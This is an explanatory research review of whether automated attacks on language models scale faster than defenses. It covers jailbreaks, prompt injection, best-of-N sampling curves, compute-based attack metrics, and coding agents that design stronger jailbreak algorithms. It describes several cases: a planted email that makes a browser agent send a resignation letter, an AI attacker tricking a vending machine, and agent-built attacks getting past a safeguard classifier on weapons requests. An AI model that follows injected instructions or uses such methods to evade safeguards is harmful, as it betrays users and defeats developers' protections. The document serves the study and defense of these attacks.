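# Whether automated attacks on language models scale faster than automated defenses

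## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon or breaking into someone else's computer. Users have looked for ways around these refusals since the first public chatbots, at first by hand. Software now does much of this searching, as well as much of the work of fixing the weaknesses. Both tasks use computing power ("compute"), and either side can buy more of it. To find out whether automated attacks scale faster than automated defenses, we can ask whether more or fewer attacks get through when both sides double their spending on compute.

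### Attacks and defenses

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes it as a "direct prompting attack" because the attacker is the person typing. In a harmless example, a supermarket sets its recipe assistant to discuss only cooking, but a customer words a request so that the assistant writes a limerick about football. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at success on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The customer's wording would be similarly universal if it also got the assistant to give tax advice and review films.

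In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a staged example. A user asks a browser agent (a model that can click and type on the user's behalf) to draft an out-of-office reply, but a planted email in the inbox causes it to send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. NIST explains that such attacks are possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. It calls this kind of attack "indirect" prompt injection. In "direct" prompt injection, the user types the overriding instruction, so it closely resembles a jailbreak.

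Automated attack discovery means using software, often another AI model, to search for either sort of attack. Commonly, an attacker model proposes an input, the target model responds, a judge model scores the response, and the attacker model tries again. This process can run without a human. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes such an attacker used against an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real machine to cut an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order.

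Automated defense comes in two main forms. Adversarial training repeatedly finds attacks on a model and trains the model to resist them. For example, after OpenAI's software found the resignation-letter attack, the company trained its browser agent to resist it, so that the agent would read the planted email and still write the out-of-office reply. The other form is a safeguard classifier, a separate model or probe that screens requests, internal signals or replies for harmful content. It works like a spam filter and doesn't change the model it protects. Developers also have cruder tools, such as banning accounts or capping the number of queries.

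What an attacker can do depends on how much of the model they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which small change to the input would push the model towards complying. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's replies and has to learn from those. A developer always has white-box access to its own model, but outsiders have it only if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. An attacker facing a closed model can still develop an attack on an open one and try it on the closed model, though it may not work there.

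### Counting successes and counting effort

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempted requests on which it works within a stated budget. Reports often don't state the budget prominently, though it can greatly change the rate. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the vending-machine attacker, counts a test case as broken if at least one attack on it works, and plots the share of broken cases against the number of queries. OpenAI's announcement of the same system also includes a chart that averages over single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, the same attack on the same model would score 5% averaged over single attempts, but it would break about 40% of cases with ten attempts at each and over 99% with a hundred.

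An attack's measured success also depends on which cases are counted. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) mostly studies models that sort text into two categories, such as spam and not spam. It counts only the texts that the model sorted correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Otherwise, a model that was already bad at spotting spam would appear to have been attacked successfully.

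Even when the budget is stated, the number of tries is a poor measure of effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that complies with a harmful request at once and one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If ten tries are allowed, both have an attack success rate of 100%. Tries also differ in how much computation they take. One well-known white-box attack runs 128 candidate wordings through the model at every step, while a template attack just inserts the request into a prewritten prompt and sends it. Other branches of computer security report a "work factor", the computational effort an adversary needs to break a system, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want the same for language models.

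Their unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a standard language model the count is easy to estimate. Processing a text takes about

2 × N × L

Running a language model once on a text takes about 2NL floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) and L is the length of the text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Processing 300 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 4.8 trillion FLOP. White-box attacks also work backwards through the model to find which changes to the input would help, which adds roughly 9.6 trillion FLOP.

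FLOPs are a useful measure because the count doesn't depend on which chips do the work or how well an engineer has arranged it, and one multiplication converts it to energy, chip-hours or dollars. But two attacks with the same FLOP count can take very different amounts of time if only one of them can be split easily across many machines. A FLOP count also leaves out the work of human experts.

### Reading a power law

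Budgets for attack and defense can differ by factors of thousands or millions, so researchers usually plot them on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the quantity by ten. A graph with two such axes is a log-log plot. It is useful mainly because a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, appears as a straight line.

Let D be the compute that a defender has spent, and A the compute that an attacker then needs to reach some fixed success rate. Suppose that

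A = k × D^s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log A = log k + s × log D, a line with slope s and a height that depends on k. The attack-defense slope, s, is the percentage rise in attack compute needed to keep the same success rate when defense compute rises by one percent. Each doubling of D multiplies A by 2^s, so the attacker needs about 1.4 times as much compute if s is 0.5, twice as much if s is 1, and about 2.8 times as much if s is 1.5. Howe and colleagues compare attack compute with compute used for adversarial training. Their main graph plots the two on logarithmic axes, with the success rate held at 2% and dashed guide lines of slope 1 for comparison.

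### Three meanings of "scales faster"

People who say that attack scales faster than defense may mean that the attacker gains more from each doubling of spending. That is a claim about the slope. Or they may mean that the attacker spends less in total today, which is a claim about the level, the ratio of A to D at the budgets both sides actually have. These can point in opposite directions. Take k = 1,000 and s = 0.5, values picked for easy arithmetic and taken from no experiment:

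| Defense compute (units) | Attack compute for the same success rate | Attack units per defense unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.1 |

The attacker leads on slope throughout, since matching a hundredfold increase in defense takes only a tenfold increase in attack. But in the first row the attacker trails on level, needing 100 units for each one of the defender's. The two are even only after the defender's budget has grown ten-thousandfold, or a little over thirteen doublings. A defender whose budget will never grow that large can tolerate the unfavorable slope. The reverse is just as possible. With k = 0.001 and s = 1.5, the defender leads on slope, yet an attack needs only one unit against a defense budget of 100.

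Such a line may be unreliable far past the measured points. It also describes one attack against one defense on one model. A new model or a new kind of attack can shift the line up or down and change its slope.

The remaining meaning is about money, and asks which side spends less once prices and wages are included. FLOP don't cost everyone the same. A developer runs its own models in bulk, while an attacker may pay retail prices per query or use a free open model on a rented chip. I think wages matter more than computing prices for most attacks that need a specialist, and the two change differently.

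*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a paper on how language models help criminal hackers, estimates that the cost of a given level of model performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 over three years, while human labor gets no cheaper.

If an attack takes $50 of compute and ten hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, it costs $1,050, and a tenfold fall in computing prices reduces that only to $1,005. If software replaces the specialist but uses another $400 of compute, the attack costs $450, and the same fall in prices reduces that to $45. Defenders who replace human testers with software get the same benefit, so cheaper compute favors whichever side has automated more of its work.

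Measuring in money also accounts for the attacker's payoff. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that attackers choose by return on investment, so a defender can succeed by making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, even if they remain possible. This works well against fraudsters, but less well against someone who wants a weapon and isn't seeking profit.

### What "equal compute" leaves open

Giving attackers and defenders the same budget may not make the comparison fair, because the two sides use their budgets differently. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model once, and the result protects every later use of that model. An attacker may run a new attack for each harmful request, or develop a universal jailbreak once and reuse it.

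Suppose a developer uses 10^21 FLOP for adversarial training, and breaking the model on one request then takes 10^15 FLOP. The training takes a million times as much compute as one attack, but the same amount as a year's attacks if there are a million of them. If a universal jailbreak takes 10^18 FLOP to find, it matches the compute of separate attacks after a thousand requests, and anyone who copies it from a web forum needs almost no compute. The developer can patch it, and the count of requests then starts again with the next jailbreak.

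Some defenses also use compute for as long as they run. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak defenses, sorts them by whether they use compute in training, in a single pass over each request, or in several passes. A safeguard classifier has to screen harmless requests along with harmful ones. If a model answers a billion requests a day at 10^13 FLOP each, a classifier that adds one percent uses 10^20 FLOP a day, and in ten days it uses as much compute as the training run above.

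Howe and colleagues count attack compute per example and defense compute per training run. That choice distorts the slope less than the level. If attackers make n attacks instead of one, and n stays fixed as the defense grows, their total compute is n × k × D^s. The slope stays the same, but the level rises by a factor of n, and nobody outside the developer has a good count of n.

It is also sometimes unclear whether compute should count toward attack or defense. OpenAI trained its automated attacker with about as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run for a language model. OpenAI trained the attacker against a set of defender models, then used the attacks it found to train GPT-5.6. All of this compute served a defensive purpose, but much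 of it went into building a system that finds attacks.

### Who needs an answer

Developers need an answer to this question to set safety budgets, and sometimes release dates. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. For a company planning several years ahead, the most important figure is how fast attacks scale relative to defenses.

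Evaluators mostly measure the level, which is how hard a given model is to break now. Timm and colleagues estimate the dollar cost of breaking a model and set a minimum standard that developers should meet. Government testers also search for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic credits the American and British AI testing institutes with building automated systems that turn a weak jailbreak into a stronger one.

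In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable, reportedly after warnings that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past its safeguards (AI Safety Newsletter, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). Anthropic suspended the model for all customers and later restored it with new safeguards. Developers and governments still had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, as Anthropic noted when it proposed one. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants US agencies to meet model providers every month to monitor the "attack-defense balance", and to base later decisions on that balance.

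## How attack success grows with attempts and compute

The simplest way for an attacker to use more compute is to send the same request again. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a model that refuses once may comply the next time. An attacker can add randomness by slightly altering the wording before each try, and software can repeat this thousands of times.

Suppose that a request has probability p of working on each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

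1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance of failure shrinks exponentially. With p at 10%, every seven further tries roughly halve the chance that the attacker still has nothing.

The formula doesn't hold if the tries aren't really different. Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that it gives nearly the same reply whenever it gets the same text. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, resent unchanged requests 500 times at temperature zero and gained very little. Resending helped at normal temperature, but randomly changing the text helped much more. On three leading models of the time, 500 altered tries succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as 500 unaltered ones.

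### Requests of unequal difficulty

That formula applies to a single request. A test set mixes requests that a model will answer after a few attempts with others that it almost never answers, so the average success rate across the set follows a different curve.

A convenient way to describe the mix is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b. The share of requests with a success probability near p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and the average p is a/(a + b). A small a means that many requests have a p close to zero. To find the average failure rate after N tries, we multiply this curve by (1 − p)^N and add up over all values of p. The multiplication just raises the exponent on (1 − p) by N, so the attack success rate after N tries is

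ASR(N) = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

Here B(a, b), the Beta function, is the area under the curve p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) between 0 and 1.

If a = 1 and b = 9, the average p is 10%. Since B(1, x) is 1/x, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries is 9/(9 + N). The table compares this mixed set with a uniform one, in which every request has a p of 10%. In the last column, a fifth of the requests never work and the rest have the same distribution of p as the mixed set.

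| Tries per request | Uniform set | Mixed set | Mixed set, a fifth never work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 91.7% | 73.4% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 99.1% | 79.3% |

A test with one try per request can't distinguish the uniform set from the mixed set. After a hundred tries, one request in twelve is still unbroken in the mixed set, against about one in 38,000 in the uniform set. The easy requests in the mixed set break early, so one that has survived 90 tries is probably hard and has only a 1% chance of breaking on the next.

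After a large number of tries, N, the unbroken share of a Beta-distributed set is proportional to N^(−a), which is a power law. To cut that share tenfold, an attacker needs about ten times as many tries if a = 1 and a hundred times as many if a = 0.5.

This makes averages misleading. Half the requests in the mixed set break within nine tries, but the average number of tries needed to break a request is infinite, because a few requests with p near zero dominate the sum. In the uniform set, the average is ten. An estimate of the effort needed to break a model therefore means little unless we know which requests it covers and when the attacker gives up.

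The power law is a property of the test set, not of any single attack. Someone who wants one particular answer has a single probability p of success on each try and needs 1/p tries on average. The chance that every try has failed decays exponentially with the number of tries.

If some requests never work, the curve has a ceiling, as in the last column of the table. Ceilings are hard to confirm by sampling. A request that works on average once in a thousand tries will fail a hundred times in a row about 90% of the time, and it then looks the same as one that never works. The clearest ceilings occur when the attacker runs out of different things to try. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that use a fixed set of five or eight hand-written templates against models at temperature zero. With these attacks, more tries can't help once every template has failed on a request.

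### Whether the curve is really a power law

Hughes and colleagues were the first to measure how jailbreak success grows over a long range of attempts. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and sent each to eight models up to 10,000 times, randomly changing the text each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. It complied with 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 89% within 10,000 attempts.

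Those models are long out of date, but the shape of the curve is still under dispute. Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of tries. When success is close to 100%, this quantity nearly equals the unbroken share. Using only the first 1,000 tries, they predicted success at 7,200 or 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. However, the fit underestimated success against the models that ended up most broken, and failed attacks on GPT-4o fell slightly faster than a power law.

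In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why attack success follows a power law, when independent attempts at a single request should make the failure rate fall exponentially. They reanalyzed the same jailbreak data, along with data on models making repeated attempts at mathematics problems. The failure rate on each individual request or problem did fall exponentially. The average across requests follows a power law only if enough of them have a per-attempt success probability p near zero. Specifically, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls as N^(−b) if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). The Beta distribution has this property, with b equal to its parameter a.

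This also explained an exception in the original data, where the curve for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so the set contained no very hard requests to slow the decline.

If the mix of difficulties determines the curve, a small test should be enough to predict a large attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried this with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 100 tries per request, fitted a Beta distribution to the results and predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their preferred formula starts from the rate measured after n tries and extends it with the fitted exponent:

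ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^a

Feng and colleagues' predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Estimating each request's success probability p separately from its 100 tries was off by 12.04 points. That method predicts too little success because it assumes that a request with no successes so far can never succeed. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true success rate was 93%. The separate estimates predicted 77%, and Feng and colleagues predicted 89%.

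Several later results suggest that the Beta distribution is too simple. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) applied it to a stronger attack on three open models with a defense in place, and added a share of requests on which the attack never succeeds, as in the last column of the table above. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted curve gave 55.3% success at 100 tries, but the measured rate was 67.0%. The curve predicted 64.5% at 1,000 tries, below the rate measured at 100.

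A single Beta curve couldn't describe the success probabilities well because they had two peaks. Attacks succeeded on nearly every try for some requests and only rarely for many others. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curve by a cruder method than Feng and colleagues did. The formula from Feng and colleagues starts at the measured rate, so it always matches that rate, but it takes its exponent from the fitted Beta curve and could still be wrong at larger numbers of attempts.

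A different challenge came from Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They compared plain harmful requests with requests to which they had added a string of text optimized to weaken refusals. (They call these jailbreaks prompt injections.) With plain requests, the unbroken share fell as a power law. With the added string, it could fall as a power law multiplied by an exponential:

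C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If the added string gives even the safest request a minimum chance of succeeding on each try, μ is positive and the exponential eventually dominates. If that chance is 1%, the exponential factor is 0.37 after 100 tries and about 0.00004 after 1,000. Halder and colleagues saw this acceleration on Llama 3.2 3B but not on a much stronger OpenAI model, which stayed close to the power law even under attack.

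*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and this account of the exponential. Biroli attacked open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with 400 harmful requests, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text. In a longer run on two of the models, he made 10,000 tries per request. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with a log-normal, which has fewer requests whose chance of success per try is extremely close to zero. Under the log-normal, the exponent climbs slowly as N grows.

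On this view, the curve switches to an exponential because the test set is finite. Once N is large enough to break the hardest request in the set, the curve falls exponentially however the model behaves. Among 100 requests drawn from the mixed distribution above, an attack on the hardest will typically succeed about once in 900 tries, so the power law should end at around 900 tries. With 10,000 requests, it should hold until about 90,000. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the switch did move to larger N as the subsets grew.

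That is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it doesn't settle what caused the acceleration Halder and colleagues found. Theirs appeared when they added an optimized string, and Biroli tested only random noise. Both explanations depend on the hardest request having a p above zero, and both could be true. Repeating the optimized attack on a much larger set of requests would separate them. If the break stayed where it was, the attack would be responsible.

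The choice of curve matters for long extrapolations. Biroli used tests of up to 100 tries to predict the unbroken share at up to 10,000, across several ways of judging success. The new model was off by a factor of at most about 1.2, the Beta method of Feng and colleagues by up to 2, and a plain power law by up to 20. Because the exponent rises with N, a power law fitted to a short test tends to make a model look safer against a persistent attacker than it is.

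### False successes

All of these curves depend on an automated judge, and repeated sampling magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand as harmful, an attack that never works will appear to succeed at least once on 63% of requests after 1,000 tries per request.

Real judges can do worse than that. Biroli had people check a sample of the replies that two judge models had flagged as unsafe. The first judge flagged 4.4% of all replies, and only 14% of those sampled were harmful. The second flagged 0.3% of the same replies, and 79% of those sampled were harmful. The new model extrapolated well with either judge's labels, so a bad judge seems to distort the curve's shape less than its height. Under the second judge's labels, as many as 43 of the 400 requests never produced a reply marked unsafe.

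Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged reply by hand to catch the judge's errors, but this produced a false plateau in attack success for two of the models. Their software stopped retrying a request as soon as the judge reported a success, so when a person later overruled the judge, that request counted as a failure without having had its full 10,000 tries.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) leaves open how many of the extra successes from repeated sampling are genuine. Some may be incoherent replies that the judge misclassified as successes.

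### What repeated sampling implies for defense

Much of this dispute doesn't matter if we only want to know how many more tries a defense forces the attacker to make. When the chance p that a single try succeeds is small, the chance that all N tries fail is close to e^(−pN), which depends only on the product of p and N. So if a defense makes every request ten times less likely to work on each try, the attacker needs ten times as many tries for the same success rate, however much the requests vary in difficulty.

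The attack-defense slope against this kind of attacker therefore depends on how fast p falls as the defender uses more compute. The slope is 1 if doubling defense compute halves p for every request, and 0.5 if halving p takes four times as much compute.

Real defenses rarely lower p equally for every request. Biroli's model implies that a wide spread of difficulties helps against an attacker with a large budget, because a few requests remain nearly out of reach. However, attacks on other requests succeed quickly, which makes the defended language model look worse in a short test. A developer worried mainly about weapons might accept this if the weapons requests were the hard ones, but an average over the test set wouldn't show whether they were.

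An attacker can also raise p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, rather than N, the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues did this by combining random text changes with another known jailbreak technique. The combination cut the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274, a more than twentyfold reduction.

### From tries to compute

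Counting tries works well for repeated sampling, where each try uses about the same amount of compute. To compare different kinds of attack, Ehghaghi and colleagues count FLOP instead. At each step of an attack, they add up the computation used by the target model, the judge and any attacker model, stopping when the attack succeeds. They then plot the average FLOP used per request against the share of requests broken, which gives a risk-compute curve. The curve's main summary is the compute to 50% risk, the average FLOP per request at which half the requests have been broken.

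Ehghaghi and colleagues compare three types of attack. Each step of a template attack takes one reply from the target and one verdict from the judge. A rewriting attack adds a call to an attacker model, which revises the prompt after each failure. The white-box gradient attack tries 128 candidate wordings at every step, and they count its backward pass as three more runs of the target.

Against an 8-billion-parameter target model, the search in one gradient step takes about 210 trillion FLOP with a 100-token prompt, roughly fifty times as much as generating a 250-token reply.

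The table gives some of their results on HarmBench. Each cell shows the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of FLOP, with the share of requests broken within ten queries in brackets. A dash means the attack never reached 50% risk.

| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
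| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, after supervised training | – (31%) | – (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | – (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

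Increasing the target model's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed for the gradient attack 20-fold, but only 2.8-fold for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little.

Part of this contrast comes from how compute is counted. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 14 times as much compute. A gradient step consists mostly of such runs, so the compute it needs would rise steeply even if the larger model were no harder to break. In the template attack, much of the compute goes to the judge, which is the same 8-billion-parameter model for every target. Ten replies from the smallest target take only about 2.5 trillion FLOP, so most of the 8.2 trillion in the table must be the judge's.

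The success rates are more reliable evidence, and they support the same conclusion. As the model grew, the gradient attack's success rate within ten queries fell from 99% to 73%, while the template attack's fell only to 94% from the same starting point. Howe and colleagues likewise found that larger models aren't consistently more robust without explicit safety training. The developer also has to pay 14 times as much to run the larger model for every user, so size alone looks like poor value as a defense against attacks that take little compute.

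### More training can make a model easier to break

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training. It was most robust after supervised training on example answers, the first stage after the initial training on text. At that point, neither the gradient attack nor the rewriting attack broke half the requests. The next stage trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the last used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. After the last stage, the template attack needed half as much compute as it had after supervised training, and it broke 90% of requests within ten queries, up from 50%.

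Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewarding correct results made careful refusals less of a priority. They didn't test these explanations separately. Still, the result is a reason not to count all of a developer's later training as defense, since some of it may help the attacker.

Safety training also had mixed effects. Against a safety-trained version of Qwen3, the rewriting attack needed 43% more compute to reach 50% risk than it did against the original, and the template attack needed 16% more. But the gradient attack broke 67% of requests, up from 36%. This is probably because the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, while gradient attacks produce odd strings of characters.

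The protection also varied by subject. On the safety-trained model, the compute the template attack needed to reach 50% risk differed about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. In cybercrime, the attacker gained more success per FLOP than on the original model. The low overall average doesn't affect an attacker interested only in cybercrime, so a single slope for the whole model could mislead a developer about the risks it cares about most.

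Risk-compute curves can also cross. Under the rewriting attack, the original Qwen3 was harder to break than the safety-trained version at very low compute budgets, but easier at larger ones. The curves also make it possible to compare two attacks when neither reaches 50% success. On the supervised version of Tulu 3, the rewriting attack gained seven times as much success per FLOP as the gradient attack.

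These experiments cover only the beginning of the curve, because the attacks had at most ten queries, a thousandth of the number Hughes and colleagues allowed. With more queries, a dash in the table might well become a number. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tried gradient attacks prepared on one model and used on another, but they ran no attacks designed around a particular defense. The rankings held up well on a second set of harmful requests.

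In March 2026, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran independently compared four types of attack by compute, measured in FLOPs. They fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. This differs from the power law for repeated sampling, but the two studies model different processes. Wang and colleagues treat each attack as a search that improves its prompt as it goes, so its attempts aren't independent draws with a fixed chance of success.

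### Which budget to count

Developers of commercial models seldom publish a model's size, so outsiders have to guess how many FLOP a reply takes. He and colleagues also argue that FLOP don't capture the limit that matters most to many attackers. Each query to a commercial model counts against a rate limit and may trigger the company's abuse detection, while an attacker can run an open model at home as often as the hardware allows. Two attacks with equal FLOP can therefore carry very different risks of getting the attacker banned.

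Researchers have proposed counting calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker's own model. They tested eleven attacks on five models this way, with up to 100 target calls per request.

Which attack succeeded more often depended on the number of attempts. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that searches through a tree of candidate prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for random text changes. After 100 calls, random changes had succeeded on 96.0% and the tree search on 91.5%. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. A model trained to write adversarial text beat random changes on a single try but fell behind at 15 tries. By 1,000 tries, its success rate was 75%, compared with 93% for random changes.

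Simple attacks did surprisingly well under equal access. Averaged over the five models, random changes succeeded on 81.3% of requests within 100 calls, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that used an attacker model. On GPT-4o they succeeded on 54.5%, close to the 50% that Hughes and colleagues had reported for the same number of tries. The best set of hand-written templates averaged 90.7% with only eight calls. Writing those templates took time and skill, which a count of calls also leaves out.

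The exception was an attack that disguises the request by rewriting it repeatedly, which succeeded on 98.7% of requests and averaged only 3.9 target calls. But it can rewrite a prompt up to ten times before sending it, so much of its work happens before it calls the target. In a further test with up to 20 target calls, the rewriting attack made about 19 calls to the attacker model per request, the tree search made about 50, and random text changes made none. An attacker who fears a ban would pick the rewriting attack, while one without access to a second model would use random changes or templates.

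That further test included newer models, on which random changes did badly. With up to 20 calls, they succeeded on 7% of requests on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tree search reached 50%, 12% and 43%, and the rewriting attack 31%, 54% and 21%. The judge was stricter than in the main test, which explains part of the drop from the older models. Still, the attack that worked best on one model was mediocre on another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a more extreme case, in which one family of attacks fell from the top of a ranking to the bottom after the evaluation procedure changed.

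Counting target calls also ignores the length of each prompt and the price of each call, as He et al. note. Their tests didn't cover attacks spread over a long conversation. The right unit depends on which resource the attacker is short of. Someone who has downloaded an open model can query it without being noticed, so FLOP are a good measure of the effort. Against a commercial model that suspends suspicious accounts, an attacker may run out of calls well before running out of compute.

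## AI systems that search for attacks and improve the search

An attacker who sends more tries or runs a search for longer moves along a curve of required compute that someone could have measured in advance, while a better attack method shifts the curve. Suppose the compute A needed to attack a defense that used compute D follows the power law A = k × D^s. A method that needs a tenth of the compute at every level of defense divides k by ten and does not change the exponent s.

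The defender can use more compute to make up for this, but how much more depends on the slope s. If a new method divides k by m, the defender has to multiply the defense compute D by m^(1/s) to make attacks as hard as before. For m = 10, that means multiplying D by 10 if s is 1, by 100 if s is 0.5, and by 4.6 if s is 1.5. Human researchers used to find all of these methods, but AI agents now find some of them and can do so cheaply.

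### Agents that do research on attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) gave a coding agent the code and scores of 33 published white-box attacks, and a script that tested any new attack under a fixed FLOP budget. The agent, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the scores, wrote a new program to search for jailbreaks, tested it and repeated the process. Because the budget was fixed, any gain over the older methods had to come from using the same compute better.

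One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safeguard classifier from OpenAI. The researchers optimized each attack on a single harmful request and tested it on 40 others, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best published method got past the classifier on 48% of them, while the best algorithms from two independent agent runs got past it on 75% and 80%. The researchers chose the variant from each run that did best on those same 40 requests, which somewhat inflates the agent's results, but luck alone is unlikely to produce a lead of around 30 points twice.

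The other experiment tested whether a method found on some models works on different ones. The agents developed their algorithms only by trying to make three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, produce random strings of text. The researchers then ran the algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model adversarially trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test tasks, compared with 82% for the best published method after automated tuning.

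Only the algorithm carried over to the new model, where it still had to search for a new attack using that model's internal numbers. None of this works directly on a closed model, which the researchers give as one reason to expect little serious misuse.

The gains were also uneven. The table gives the loss on random strings that the agents hadn't practised on. Loss measures how far a model is from producing the target text, and zero means the model is certain to produce it. Each cell shows the loss from the best method for that model, so a column mixes several methods.

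| Model attacked | Best published method, tuned or untuned | Best agent-designed method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 3.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (not used in the search) | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B (not used in the search) | 2.01 | 0.40 |

A published method was still the best on two of the five models, including Llama-2-7B, which the agent had practised on for 44 of its 100 experiments. A better method may therefore greatly reduce the resources needed to attack one model without reducing them at all for another.

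Finding the better methods took little compute. In the classifier experiment, each trial had a budget of 10^15 FLOP, so 100 trials would use about 10^17 FLOP, or a few times that if the researchers repeated trials with different random starts. A single attack in the final test had a budget of 3 × 10^17 FLOP. These figures leave out the compute used by the agent itself, which may well have been larger. Still, an attacker only has to run the search once and can use the result in every later attack. The researchers published their code, so other attackers don't need to run the search themselves.

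### Whether recombining old methods is enough

Most of the agents' progress came from merging parts of published attacks and adjusting numerical settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had got stuck.

The agents also depended heavily on the library of methods. In a separate test on Qwen-2.5-7B, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 when it started with all 33 methods, but only 2.12 when it started with one. GPT-5.5's losses were 1.06 and 6.03. Both agents had internet access throughout, and Claude used it to find another published method, so the one-method condition didn't limit the agents to that method.

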